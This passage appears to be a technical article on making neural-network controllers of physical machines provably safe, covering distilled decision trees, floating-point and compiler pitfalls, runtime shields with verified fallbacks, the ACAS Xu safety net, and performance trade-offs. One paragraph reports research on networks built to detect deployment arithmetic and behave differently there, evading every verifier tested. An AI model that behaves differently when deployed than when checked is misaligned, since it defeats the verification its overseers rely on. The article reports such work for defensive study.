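In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the number of nodes in a tree matters less for verification than how often the sets of reachable states straddle a threshold. They tried and failed to verify a cart-pole system that starts with the pole hanging down. An engineer who wants a proof will therefore probably have to try several trees, and may have to accept a narrower set of starting states or a simpler task.

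### From the model to the machine

Suppose the manufacturer of balancing scooters now has a proof for its tree. The model f contains a mass and a friction coefficient, but riders differ in weight and bearings wear. The verifier can allow for this by treating the mass as a range and including every push d up to some maximum. Wider ranges cover more riders, but they also give larger boxes, which produce more false alarms and may make the proof fail.

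Software can also check the model while the machine runs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) generates software that compares successive sensor readings with what the model allows. In the example, a robot drives along a corridor at no more than a known top speed. If the measured distance to an obstacle shrinks faster than that speed permits, the model no longer describes reality and the software reports an error. The error alerts the operator that the guarantee has lapsed, but doesn't restore it.

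The proof also holds only for the starting states it covers. According to König and colleagues, earlier mountain-car proofs, including that of Schilling and colleagues, covered only 15–30% of the starting positions that the task allows. A proof for a scooter that starts within 20° of upright does not apply if someone switches it on while it is lying on its side. The manufacturer can address this by preventing the motor from starting in any state the proof doesn't cover.

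The horizon is harder to enforce. At 0.02 seconds per step, a 200-step proof covers four seconds, but a 20-minute ride has 60,000 steps. The proof can cover the whole ride only if the scooter provably returns to the starting set repeatedly, or if the verifier finds an invariant. For a product in continuous use, I would treat a short-horizon proof as a thorough test of the first few seconds.

Sensors add an error to the state before the tree sees it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include this error in the closed loop:

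```
next state = f(x, π(x + e), d)
```

The verifier has to show that the system stays safe for the worst possible error e within a stated bound. Suppose the pendulum's measured lean can be wrong by 0.01 radians. When the true lean is between −0.01 and 0.01, the tree may push either way, so the verifier has to follow both actions. Lin and colleagues note that engineers can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in service, although a larger bound makes the analysis more pessimistic. Engineers also need good evidence of how large the errors get.

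Discarding the neural policy may not remove every neural network from the machine. In one of Lin and colleagues' test cases, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a wing-mounted camera, and a separate controller steers. A verified tree that replaced this controller would still depend on the camera network. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played Atari Pong from screen images, but their tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead. In a real product, the software that extracts those numbers would be part of the deployed controller, and a proof about the tree would assume the numbers were correct.

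In the model, the controller usually reacts instantly, as in Schilling and colleagues' definition of a tree-controlled system. *A unified framework for modeling and implementation of hybrid systems* (2015) gives an example from an ice-cream factory where a reaction delay causes a failure. The controller should divert a product when it reaches position 10 on a conveyor. By the time the diverter switches, the product is at position 11, and it goes to the wrong store, even though the model without the delay is safe.

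The remedy is to include the longest possible delay in the model. Bohrer and colleagues' robot may keep driving only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least its top speed multiplied by the longest time between two decisions. At half a metre per second and 0.2 seconds, that is 10 centimetres. Engineers have to show that the real delay never exceeds the one in the model, and *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes tools that estimate a program's worst-case execution time. A small tree makes this estimate easier, because a tree of depth ten never needs more than ten comparisons. The estimate does not cover delays in the sensors, the communication link or the motor.

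### From the tree to compiled code

Turning a tree into software takes little work. *FLInt* (2022) describes a generator that writes a tree as nested if-else statements in C, with the thresholds as constants. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and near a threshold a small rounding error can abruptly change the tree's action.

If a tree tests whether a sensor value is at most 0.1 and the value is 0.1000000005, the test fails in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, both numbers round to the same stored value, so the test succeeds and the tree takes the other branch. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float*, a guide for users of a common file format for trained models, gives an example built to provoke this, in which converting a tree and the scaling of its inputs to 32-bit numbers changed a prediction by as much as 191. The largest difference fell to 0.00002 once the original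 and converted programs used matching number formats at each stage.

König and colleagues' verifier calculates with 32-bit numbers and rounds outward to allow for rounding errors. The manufacturer still has to check that the scooter's code uses the same thresholds and number format as the tree the verifier examined.

This problem is harder for neural networks, because they add up long lists of numbers and the result depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested missed the change in behavior. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a milder example, a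 standard network function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf only compares numbers, so the order of addition cannot affect it. A surrogate with formulas, such as the one-line pendulum program, does so little arithmetic that engineers can bound the rounding error.

The compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, can introduce errors. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports on three years of testing with randomly generated programs, which uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler in the study sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's *Context and motivations* describes one remedy, a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C program prescribes. The proof doesn't cover every part of the compiler, and testers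 have found bugs in the unproved parts.

Bohrer and colleagues connected all these stages for their corridor robot, from the equations of motion to the executable file. Their software calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, and a verified compiler translates it. They still have to trust a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solvers and about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof checkers. All of that is much more widely used and tested than any one scooter's controller, but the assumptions about the robot's surroundings are specific to each product, and its manufacturer has to justify them.

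## How does a verified fallback let the network stay in control?

A manufacturer that wants to keep the network's performance can leave it in control and add a verified fallback that takes over when necessary. Engineers call this runtime assurance, or the Simplex architecture, and aviation has a standard for it, ASTM F3269. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for machines that use very large networks, which are far harder to verify than the ones discussed so far.

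A runtime monitor predicts the state the network's next action would lead to and checks whether that state is acceptable. If it is, a switch sends the network's action to the motor. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's action, which often just stops the machine. When the monitor, switch and fallback form one small program that filters the network's actions, researchers call it a shield.

### Why the combination is safe

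The safety argument uses the fallback's invariant, or safe set. The fallback's own proof has already established that this set contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, and that the fallback's actions never lead out of it. In service, the software applies this rule at every step:

```
predicted = f(x, network(x))

if predicted is in the safe set:  action = network(x)
else:                             action = fallback(x)
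```

The rest is a proof by induction. The machine starts in the safe set. Suppose it is still there after some number of steps. If the monitor accepts the network's action, the next state is in the safe set because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the action, the next state is in the safe set because the fallback never leads out of it. The machine therefore never leaves the safe set, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

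The argument requires no assumptions about the network. It would hold even if the network picked its actions at random, although the fallback would then be in control much of the time.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), co-authored by Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, states a similar argument as a theorem. The theorem assumes that every state in the safe set has a safe action that leads back into the set. An action that avoids a collision now but makes one unavoidable two seconds later does not qualify.

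### One accepted and one overridden action

On the 23° pendulum task, the fallback is the three-branch program that Zhu and colleagues distilled from the network. With rounded coefficients, it is:

```
if E₁(θ, ω) ≤ 0:        a = −17.28·θ − 10.09·ω
else if E₂(θ, ω) ≤ 0:   a = −17.34·θ − 10.74·ω
else if E₃(θ, ω) ≤ 0:   a = −25.79·θ − 16.25·ω
else:                   abort
```

With angles in radians, the third polynomial is:

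```
E₃ = 115496θ⁴ + 64763θ³ω + 85376θ²ω² + 21365θω³ + 7661ω⁴
     − 111271θ³ − 54416θ²ω − 66684θω² − 8742ω³
     + 33701θ² + 11736θω + 12503ω² − 1185
```

The safe set consists of all states where at least one of the three polynomials is zero or negative. Checking whether a state is in the set takes only multiplications and additions.

To try the shield by hand, take a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 metre, ignore damping, replace sin θ with θ, and use steps of 0.01 seconds. Suppose it leans 0.30 radians (17°) to the right and is falling further right at 0.35 radians per second. E₁ and E₂ are positive there, but E₃ is about −53, so the state is in the safe set. The prediction for the next step is:

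```
next θ = 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.35             = 0.3035
next ω = 0.35 + 0.01 × (9.8 × 0.30 + a) = 0.3794 + 0.01·a
```

Now consider two torques that the network might choose, and the torque that the program would choose:

| Torque (newton metres) | Next ω | E₃ at the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, from the network | 0.339 | −61 | accepted |
| +3, from the network | 0.409 | +18 | overridden |
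| −13.4, from the program | 0.245 | −121 | sent to the motor in place of +3 |

A torque of +3 pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already falling. E₁ and E₂ are positive at the resulting state, so the shield sends the program's torque instead. The accepted torque of −4 is less than a third of what the program would apply. The shield requires the network only to stay in the safe set, not to imitate the program.

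The pendulum leans only 17.4° in the rejected state, so it hasn't failed, but nobody has proved that the program can recover from that state. If the pendulum got there anyway, the program would reach its last line, "abort".

With no torque, the predicted angular velocity is 0.379 and E₃ is about −21, so the shield accepts. But a disturbance that adds 0.03 radians per second during that step would take the pendulum to the state that the shield rejected in the table. The monitor therefore has to check every next state that the assumed disturbances allow, not just the most likely one.

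### What engineers must prove

The network needs no safety proof, but everything that protects the machine from it needs some kind of assurance:

| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Fallback and safe set | The proof of the safe set holds for the fallback's deployed code |
| Prediction model | The real next state is always among the predicted ones |
| Sensors | The measured state is within a stated error of the true state |
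| Monitor | It never accepts an action that could lead out of the safe set |
| Switch | It sends the fallback's action after a rejection, or when the network gives no answer in time |
| Timing | The prediction, the check and the fallback finish before the action is due |

The network also has to be isolated from the monitor. If the network's code can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time, the safety argument depends on the network.

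*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) analyses a monitor that observes the machine at regular intervals of ε and must give a warning at least a time h in advance, where h might be the time a vehicle needs to stop. A check takes up to ε to finish, and its result must then remain valid for another ε, until the next result arrives. Each check must therefore look ahead by 2ε + h and finish in less than ε. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 2 seconds, the monitor has less than 0.1 seconds to check the next 2.2 seconds. If it takes longer, the proof that its warnings come in time no longer applies.

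Their monitor also does part of the proof while the machine is running. It verifies a certificate such as E only in the region the machine could reach soon, rather than over all states beforehand. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. For a machine with four variables, a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points, while a single path through the same space needs about 100. The drawback is that a faulty certificate may be discovered only once the machine is running, when it must still have a safe way to respond.

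### Safe sets that are too small

An override is unnecessary if the network's action was safe but led to a state outside the proved set. Such overrides reduce performance and are common when the set is small. Polynomials of higher degree can describe larger sets. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the number of overrides on the pendulum from 40,542 to 30,787. But on a self-driving task, the same change increased the shield's running-time overhead from 7% to 27%. For a line of eight cars, the solver found no suitable polynomial of degree 8 within two hours.

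Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, avoid polynomials altogether. Their shield compares the network's action with that of a verified linear formula. For a quadcopter with attitude angle η and angular velocity ω, it is:

```
k = −0.48·η − 1.29·ω
if |network's action − k| > 0.59:  action = k
else:                              action = network's action
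```

Shi and colleagues choose the shield's threshold with an optimisation method that minimises unnecessary interventions. In their experiments, the shields corrected every unsafe command, intervened 1.5 times less often on average than those of Zhu and colleagues, and added less than half as much running time. But a proof about the formula alone does not cover the quadcopter's shield, because the network may deviate from the formula by up to 0.59 at every step. The induction also needs a proof that the quadcopter tolerates such deviations.

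Bansal and colleagues reduce the drawbacks of an override in another way. When an action fails the safety check, their safety software sends the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, to the driving software and requests a new action. It overrides only if the second action also fails. This works only with driving software that accepts such constraints. The end-to-end driving network in their main experiments does not, so they tested the idea separately with a conventional planner.

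The safe set can also depend on the situation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Whether a fallback can bring the robot back in time depends on how sharply the path bends. A safe set valid for every bend is small, because it excludes any state from which the fallback could fail on even one bend. They calculate a separate set for each narrow range of curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot is operating, the monitor uses only the sets for the ranges that occur on the path ahead.

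The robot has two fallbacks. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The network's action is acceptable if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. In simulations with the same physics as the proof, the researchers reversed the unproved controller's steering for three seconds. With one fallback, the unproved controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.39 or 0.41 metres off the path, depending on the fallback. With both, that distance rose only modestly, to 0.44 metres. The robot stayed within 1 metre of the path in all 4,000 runs, even though the monitor looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead.

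On the real robot, one step was nowhere near enough. The researchers drove it around circular tracks and injected steering faults:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation, one fallback | Largest deviation, two fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof assumed simplified physics, without wheel slip or motor delays. Looking further ahead makes the fallback start earlier, which compensates for these effects. But Jäger and colleagues found how far ahead to look by trial and error, so the evidence that the real robot stays within 1 metre comes from tests. They suggest adding slip, delays and acceleration limits to the model, so that the margin would follow from the proof.

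The half-second results also show a risk of using several fallbacks. Each fallback kept the robot within the limit on its own, but with both, the robot exceeded it in three of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced these failures to switching to the faster fallback during a recovery, even though doing so is safe in the model.

### Switching back and forth

When a machine is near the edge of its safe set, the network may repeatedly push it outwards and the fallback may pull it back each time. The induction still holds, because it doesn't limit the number of switches, but the motor receives jerky commands and wears out faster. Zhu and colleagues found that, with their line of eight cars, the network's next action after each correction was unsafe again until the cars reached states where its actions were safe.

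The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for keeping it there. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is inside a small region around its path, well away from the edge of the safe set. During a recovery, the software may change fallbacks only if the new one has a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so a finite list of fallbacks allows only a finite number of changes. The researchers found no systematic effect from varying how deep inside the small region the robot had to be, probably because this robot's safe sets extend far beyond that region.

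### Faults that affect both controllers

A fallback helps only if it still works when the network fails. If the pendulum's angle sensor has slipped by 10°, the network, the monitor and the fallback all receive the same wrong angle. The monitor may classify the pendulum as inside the safe set when it is outside, and the fallback will push with the wrong force. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They can reduce the risk by giving the monitor its own sensors and by proving the safe set for a range of measurement errors, although a larger range makes the safe set smaller.

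Software can also be a common cause of failure. In the cars that Bansal and colleagues study, a neural network detects obstacles, and the safety software has its own detector, which uses the geometry of laser measurements. It brakes for every obstacle ahead, including those in the next lane. It could brake less often if it knew where the lanes were, but that information comes from a neural network.

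They represent the car's software as a graph, with arrows from each function to the functions that depend on its output, and examine which neural outputs the safety software may use. It may not use preprocessing that feeds the obstacle network, because one fault there could mislead both detectors. It may use lane detection, because lane detection neither feeds the obstacle network nor depends on it. If only the obstacle network fails, the car is as safe as before.

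If lane detection fails as well, safety software that uses the lanes gives less protection than software that ignores them. Suppose a fault has a 50% chance of passing along each connection. The combined fault then has a 75% chance of reaching the car's final driving decision without safety software, 50% with safety software that ignores the lanes, and 62.5% with safety software that uses them. Bansal and colleagues accept this because the original guarantee already excludes faulty lane detection. They also assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still. Functions that are independent in software may still use the same camera, so a dirty lens could affect both.

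### Tasks with no safe fallback

A car can usually fall back on braking to a stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, so its safe set at that speed includes only states with at least 40 metres of clear road ahead. The laser detector also limits the car's speed, because it is guaranteed to detect a low obstacle only at close range. A quadcopter in flight can't safely cut its motors, so its fallback has to be able to fly. In the last seconds of a landing, there may be no action that is safe from every state the aircraft can be in.

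If no fallback can keep the machine within some set of safe states, runtime assurance gives no guarantee. The engineer can then redesign the machine or restrict the task, for example by requiring enough height to abort the landing. Adding fallbacks can help when each covers states the others do not, as with the delivery robot.

A fallback may also keep the machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most fallback systems check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A vehicle can avoid every collision and still run out of time or energy before its next checkpoint, so the framework also checks high-level commands against these limits.

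### A hybrid design for aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers have worked out a detailed design of this general kind for ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid other aircraft. Every second, ACAS Xu issues one of five instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It looks up the instruction in tables that its designers calculated in advance for combinations of distance, angles, speeds and time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts the tables' size at over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. A set of 45 neural networks approximates the tables in about 3 MB, but it had not been proven to prevent every collision.

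Here the network is the imitation and the table is the trusted original, the reverse of the pendulum's network and program. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) let networks replace most of the table and kept the rest as a "safety net". They divided the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, verification tools checked whether every instruction the network could give there was among those that the table gives for that box. If the tools could not confirm this, the box went into the safety net with its table entries. In flight, the rule is simple:

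```
if the current state is in a stored box:  use the table
else:                                     use the network
```

A shield tests the network's action at each step, whereas the hybrid relies on a complete comparison made before the flight. The hybrid also gives a different guarantee, agreement with the table, so whether the aircraft avoids collisions depends on how good the table is.

The full input space has almost 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced it to 304,000 by considering only horizontal manoeuvres and a single speed for each aircraft. A fast tool settled many of these in about 15 minutes, and slower tools worked on the others for 48 to 63 hours. The safety net took up less than 200 kilobytes, compared with more than 100 megabytes for the networks.

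Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are guaranteed to match the table exactly, but the property they checked is weaker. In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives more than one instruction, and the check allows the network to give any of them anywhere in the box. They justify using a single pair of speeds by saying it is the worst case "most of the time", which leaves some cases uncovered.

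*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) developed the safety argument further for a planned aviation standard. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) released the first public implementation, for two simplified systems, one that gives turn instructions and one that gives climb and descent instructions. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.

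| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

The safety net stores a correction for every error the network makes at the grid points, so a poor network makes the safety net larger but doesn't cause wrong answers at those points. In the climb and descent system, the network is wrong at about 2% of the points, and the corrections take up 99% of the memory. A more compact storage format could reduce the total to an estimated 20 MiB.

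The guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues proved their property for whole boxes. In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. In the turn system, 41 values cover the full circle of directions to the other aircraft, so they are 9° apart on average. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for states between the grid points to future work. They also warn that a full-scale system would be much larger, since ACAS Xu has roughly 10,000 times as many states per table section as their turn system.

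Their safety net also corrects only the errors the networks made on the computer used for the comparison. If an aircraft's computer rounds differently, a network could give a new wrong answer where two instructions have nearly equal scores, and the safety net would have no correction for it. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware or prove that the rounding can't change any answer. A shield that checks each action in service doesn't have this problem, because it tests the action the network actually produced.

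## How much performance does each option give up?

Engineers usually measure a controller's performance by its return, the total reward it collects in one run. Whoever sets up the task defines the reward, which in cart-pole is usually one point for every step the pole stays up. An option's performance loss is the network's average return minus that of the controller the manufacturer installs.

### What each action costs

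Bastani and colleagues proved that this loss equals the total cost of the surrogate's individual actions. Their definition of cost uses two quantities:

- V(s) is the average reward still to come if the network takes control in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the average reward still to come if the machine first takes action a in state s and the network takes control afterwards.

```
cost of action a in state s  =  V(s) − Q(s, a)

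average return of network − average return of surrogate
    =  average total cost of the surrogate's actions in its own runs
```

If the surrogate controls the first k steps of a run and the network controls the rest, raising k by one passes one decision from the network to the surrogate, in a state that the surrogate has reached. This lowers the average return by the loss from that decision. Raising k from zero to the length of the run replaces the network entirely, so these reductions add up to the whole loss.

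Suppose cart-pole runs last 200 steps and the network always collects all 200 points. A surrogate pushes the wrong way early on, while the pole is upright. The network could still collect every remaining point from there, so the mistake loses no points, and neither would a hundred like it. After 150 steps, the pole is leaning, the surrogate pushes the wrong way again, and the pole falls. The network would have collected another 50 points, so this mistake accounts for the surrogate's entire loss of 50 points.

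DAgger, the older imitation method that VIPER extends, counts every disagreement between the surrogate and the neural policy equally, and its upper bound on the loss can grow with the square of the run's length. In VIPER, Bastani and colleagues weight each training state by V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) of any action, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action there. Their bound grows only in proportion to the run's length, as long as the surrogate is accurate in critical states, where a wrong action forfeits all later reward. The theorem behind this bound doesn't strictly apply to VIPER's trees, because tree training doesn't meet its assumptions.

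Overall fidelity can still be a rough guide to return. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) distilled a network for the mountain-car task into trees of different depths. Fidelity predicted the trees' returns better than an error measure based on estimated future reward did. Trees of depth 7 or more matched the network or slightly outscored it. A surrogate can outscore its network by choosing better actions in some of the states where the two disagree.

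The formula also gives the loss for a network with a verified fallback. Actions that the monitor accepts are the network's own and add nothing to the loss, so only overrides can change the return. An override lowers the return if the network's action was safe and better than the fallback's, and raises it if the network's action would have ended the run in a crash.

### VIPER's results from 2018

Bastani and colleagues reported little or no loss from distillation:

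| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward mainly by running fast. Bastani and colleagues' tree for this robot earned about 4% less return than the network, but they did not verify the tree. The result shows that a very large tree can perform almost as well as a network, but not whether anyone could prove such a tree safe.

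The proofs for the Pong tree were also limited, because Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game and so could not prove that the tree never loses. They took five states and calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took just under three seconds per state. For a separately trained network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. These checks cover single decisions, so they don't show whether the tree wins.

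Cart-pole and Pong also have a maximum score, which both controllers reached, so the scores cannot reveal any remaining difference between them.

### Fifteen tasks with and without the network

Zhu and colleagues compared the two options on 15 simulated tasks. They ran each distilled program alone, then ran the network with that program as its fallback. They simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, at 0.01 seconds per step, and recorded the average number of steps the machine took to settle into a steady state, where fewer is better.

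| Task | Failures of the network alone | Overrides | Added running time | Steps, network with fallback | Steps, program alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 | 1.70 |
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 |
| Tape drive | 0 | 0 | 2.63% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| Magnetic pointer | 0 | 0 | 2.92% | 8.3 | 8.8 | 1.06 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.30 |
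| Blood glucose | 0 | 0 | 5.23% | 2,464 | 2,599 | 1.05 |
| Data-centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.75 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 | 1.36 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.71 |
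| Line of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.26 |
| Line of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.44 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.64 |

The program was slower than the network on every task, taking a median of 1.36 times as long. The satellite program took 70% longer, but the difference was only 0.04 seconds. On the self-driving task, the program took 5.1 seconds and the network 1.5. On cart-pole, the program took 19 seconds and the network 7, a difference that a user would notice.

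In the first seven tasks, the fallback never intervened, so the network behaved exactly as it would have without protection. The only drawback was 2% to 9% more running time, which doesn't reduce the return as long as the computer still finishes computing each action before it is due.

In the other eight tasks, the fallback prevented every failure. Zhu and colleagues do not give settling times for those networks without protection, so the effect of the overrides on speed is unknown. Outside the oscillator task, though, overrides affected at most 0.04% of the 5 million decisions in each task.

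The oscillator is the largest system in the comparison, with 18 state variables. Its network repeatedly drove the system across the safety limit, and the fallback intervened about 94 times per run. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe action, so about 24,000 across all runs were unnecessary. Even so, the network with its fallback settled faster than the program. The paper lists the oscillator among tasks where the program was worse by a factor of two or more, but its own figures give a factor of about 1.6. Data-centre cooling, at 2.75, does meet that threshold.

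The number of overrides can vary greatly between experiments. The pendulum had 65 here but 40,542 in the same paper's comparison of polynomial degrees, although both figures are for degree-4 polynomials. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. In another experiment, they trained a much larger cart-pole network and then lengthened the pole by 0.15 metres. The network failed only three times in 1,000 runs, and its fallback intervened eight times.

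### Why the two studies differ

On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues found no loss, while Zhu and colleagues found a slowdown of almost three times. Much of this difference comes from how they measured performance. Bastani and colleagues gave a point for every step that the pole stayed up, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured speed. Zhu and colleagues' program also keeps the pole up, so it would have had a perfect score under the points system.

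The surrogates also differ in size. VIPER's trees could grow to hundreds or thousands of nodes. Zhu and colleagues used a single linear formula for 11 of the 15 tasks and at most four for the others. They suggested that a linear program may be enough to keep a machine safe even if it cannot match the network's performance, and cited a robot that learned to stand up with a linear controller but could not learn to walk efficiently with one. Their programs were meant to protect networks rather than replace them, so a manufacturer shipping a program alone might choose a larger one and lose less performance.

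Safety requirements can reduce performance too. VIPER imitates the network first and leaves verification for later, whereas Zhu and colleagues built safety into the search for a program. They attribute the oscillator's unnecessary overrides to their penalty for unsafe states, saying it made the program favour safety over agreement with the network. When König and colleagues retrained their cart-pole trees on counterexamples, the trees' average return also fell. No experiment in either paper separates the effects of size, task and safety requirements, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

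### Size, performance and proof

VIPER's Pong trees show how quickly size can grow as performance nears the maximum. A tree with 31 nodes tied its opponent, for a return of 0. A tree with 127 nodes had a return of 20, and one with 769 nodes reached the maximum of 21. Accepting a return of 20 would therefore reduce the tree to about one-sixth the size. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach 21, and checking one state of its tree took 36 to 40 seconds, compared with three seconds for VIPER's 769-node tree.

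In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on a much larger scale, distilling networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks. The small policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks such as cart-pole, but on average they fell short of it on simulated robots and Atari games.

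The number of state variables was the best predictor of how large a good policy had to be. Some small policies could play Pong, which had 20 variables in the version tested, or make the half-cheetah, which had 17, run well. None could play Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 variables.

The best type of surrogate also depended on the task. A tree gave the best combination of simplicity and return for Pong, while a small neural network was best for landing a simulated spacecraft. An engineer who wants a policy that is easier to verify than a large network could therefore try a smaller network. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, verification time rose steeply with network size. These tests covered random questions about single decisions, which are much easier to answer than it is to prove something about whole runs.

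A tree's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to prove safe. Schilling and colleagues found that how often the sets of reachable states straddle a threshold can matter more. A tree that tests one variable at a time needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary, such as one that depends on both lean and angular velocity. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees that test weighted sums of variables instead. For landing the spacecraft, one such tree needed 32 leaves, while VIPER needed more than 1,300 for comparable performance. But the smaller tree's regions have slanted sides, like those of a tree converted from a network, so it may be harder to prove safe.

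### Chattering

Some losses do not appear in the return. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into a tree of depth 7. The network can apply any force within its limits, while the tree has only one fixed force per leaf. Both still scored the maximum return of 1,000, and the tree succeeded in all 50 test runs.

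The network applied small, smoothly changing forces and held the pole almost still. The tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, and the pole kept swinging between two angles. This rapid switching, called chattering, wastes energy on a real machine and wears out the motor and gearbox.

A tree with fixed actions chatters because it can apply only a few different forces. A balanced pole needs almost no force, but if the leaf with the closest force pushes the cart left, the cart moves out from under the pole and the pole starts to fall right. The state then crosses a threshold, and another leaf pushes the cart right. Al-Tamari and Kadour don't give a switching frequency. They put the two angles at about ±0.5 radians, which cannot be right, because their own rules end a run at 0.2095 radians.

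Engineers can reduce chattering by adding intermediate actions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes the same problem in a quadrotor that alternates between full and minimum thrust as it flies through a narrow gate, and suggests adding a third thrust level halfway between the two. A tree can also have a formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. Bastani and colleagues did this for the cart-pole tree they proved stable, so its force shrinks as the pole approaches upright. Zhu and colleagues' programs use linear formulas throughout.

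Discarding the network can even make control smoother. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), rapid oscillation is a significant obstacle to using neural policies on real machines, because small changes in the state can cause large changes in the action. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a network for a car-racing simulator into a short program and found that programs could drive more smoothly than networks. A manufacturer therefore has to measure oscillation in both controllers, since it can't be inferred from the return or the type of controller.

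### Trees without a network to imitate

Part of the performance lost in distillation comes from imitating the original policy. Vos and Verwer (2023) demonstrated this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes in the ice. The best unrestricted policy often passes through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its small tree's leaves to copy that policy's actions there. The tree never reached the right side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

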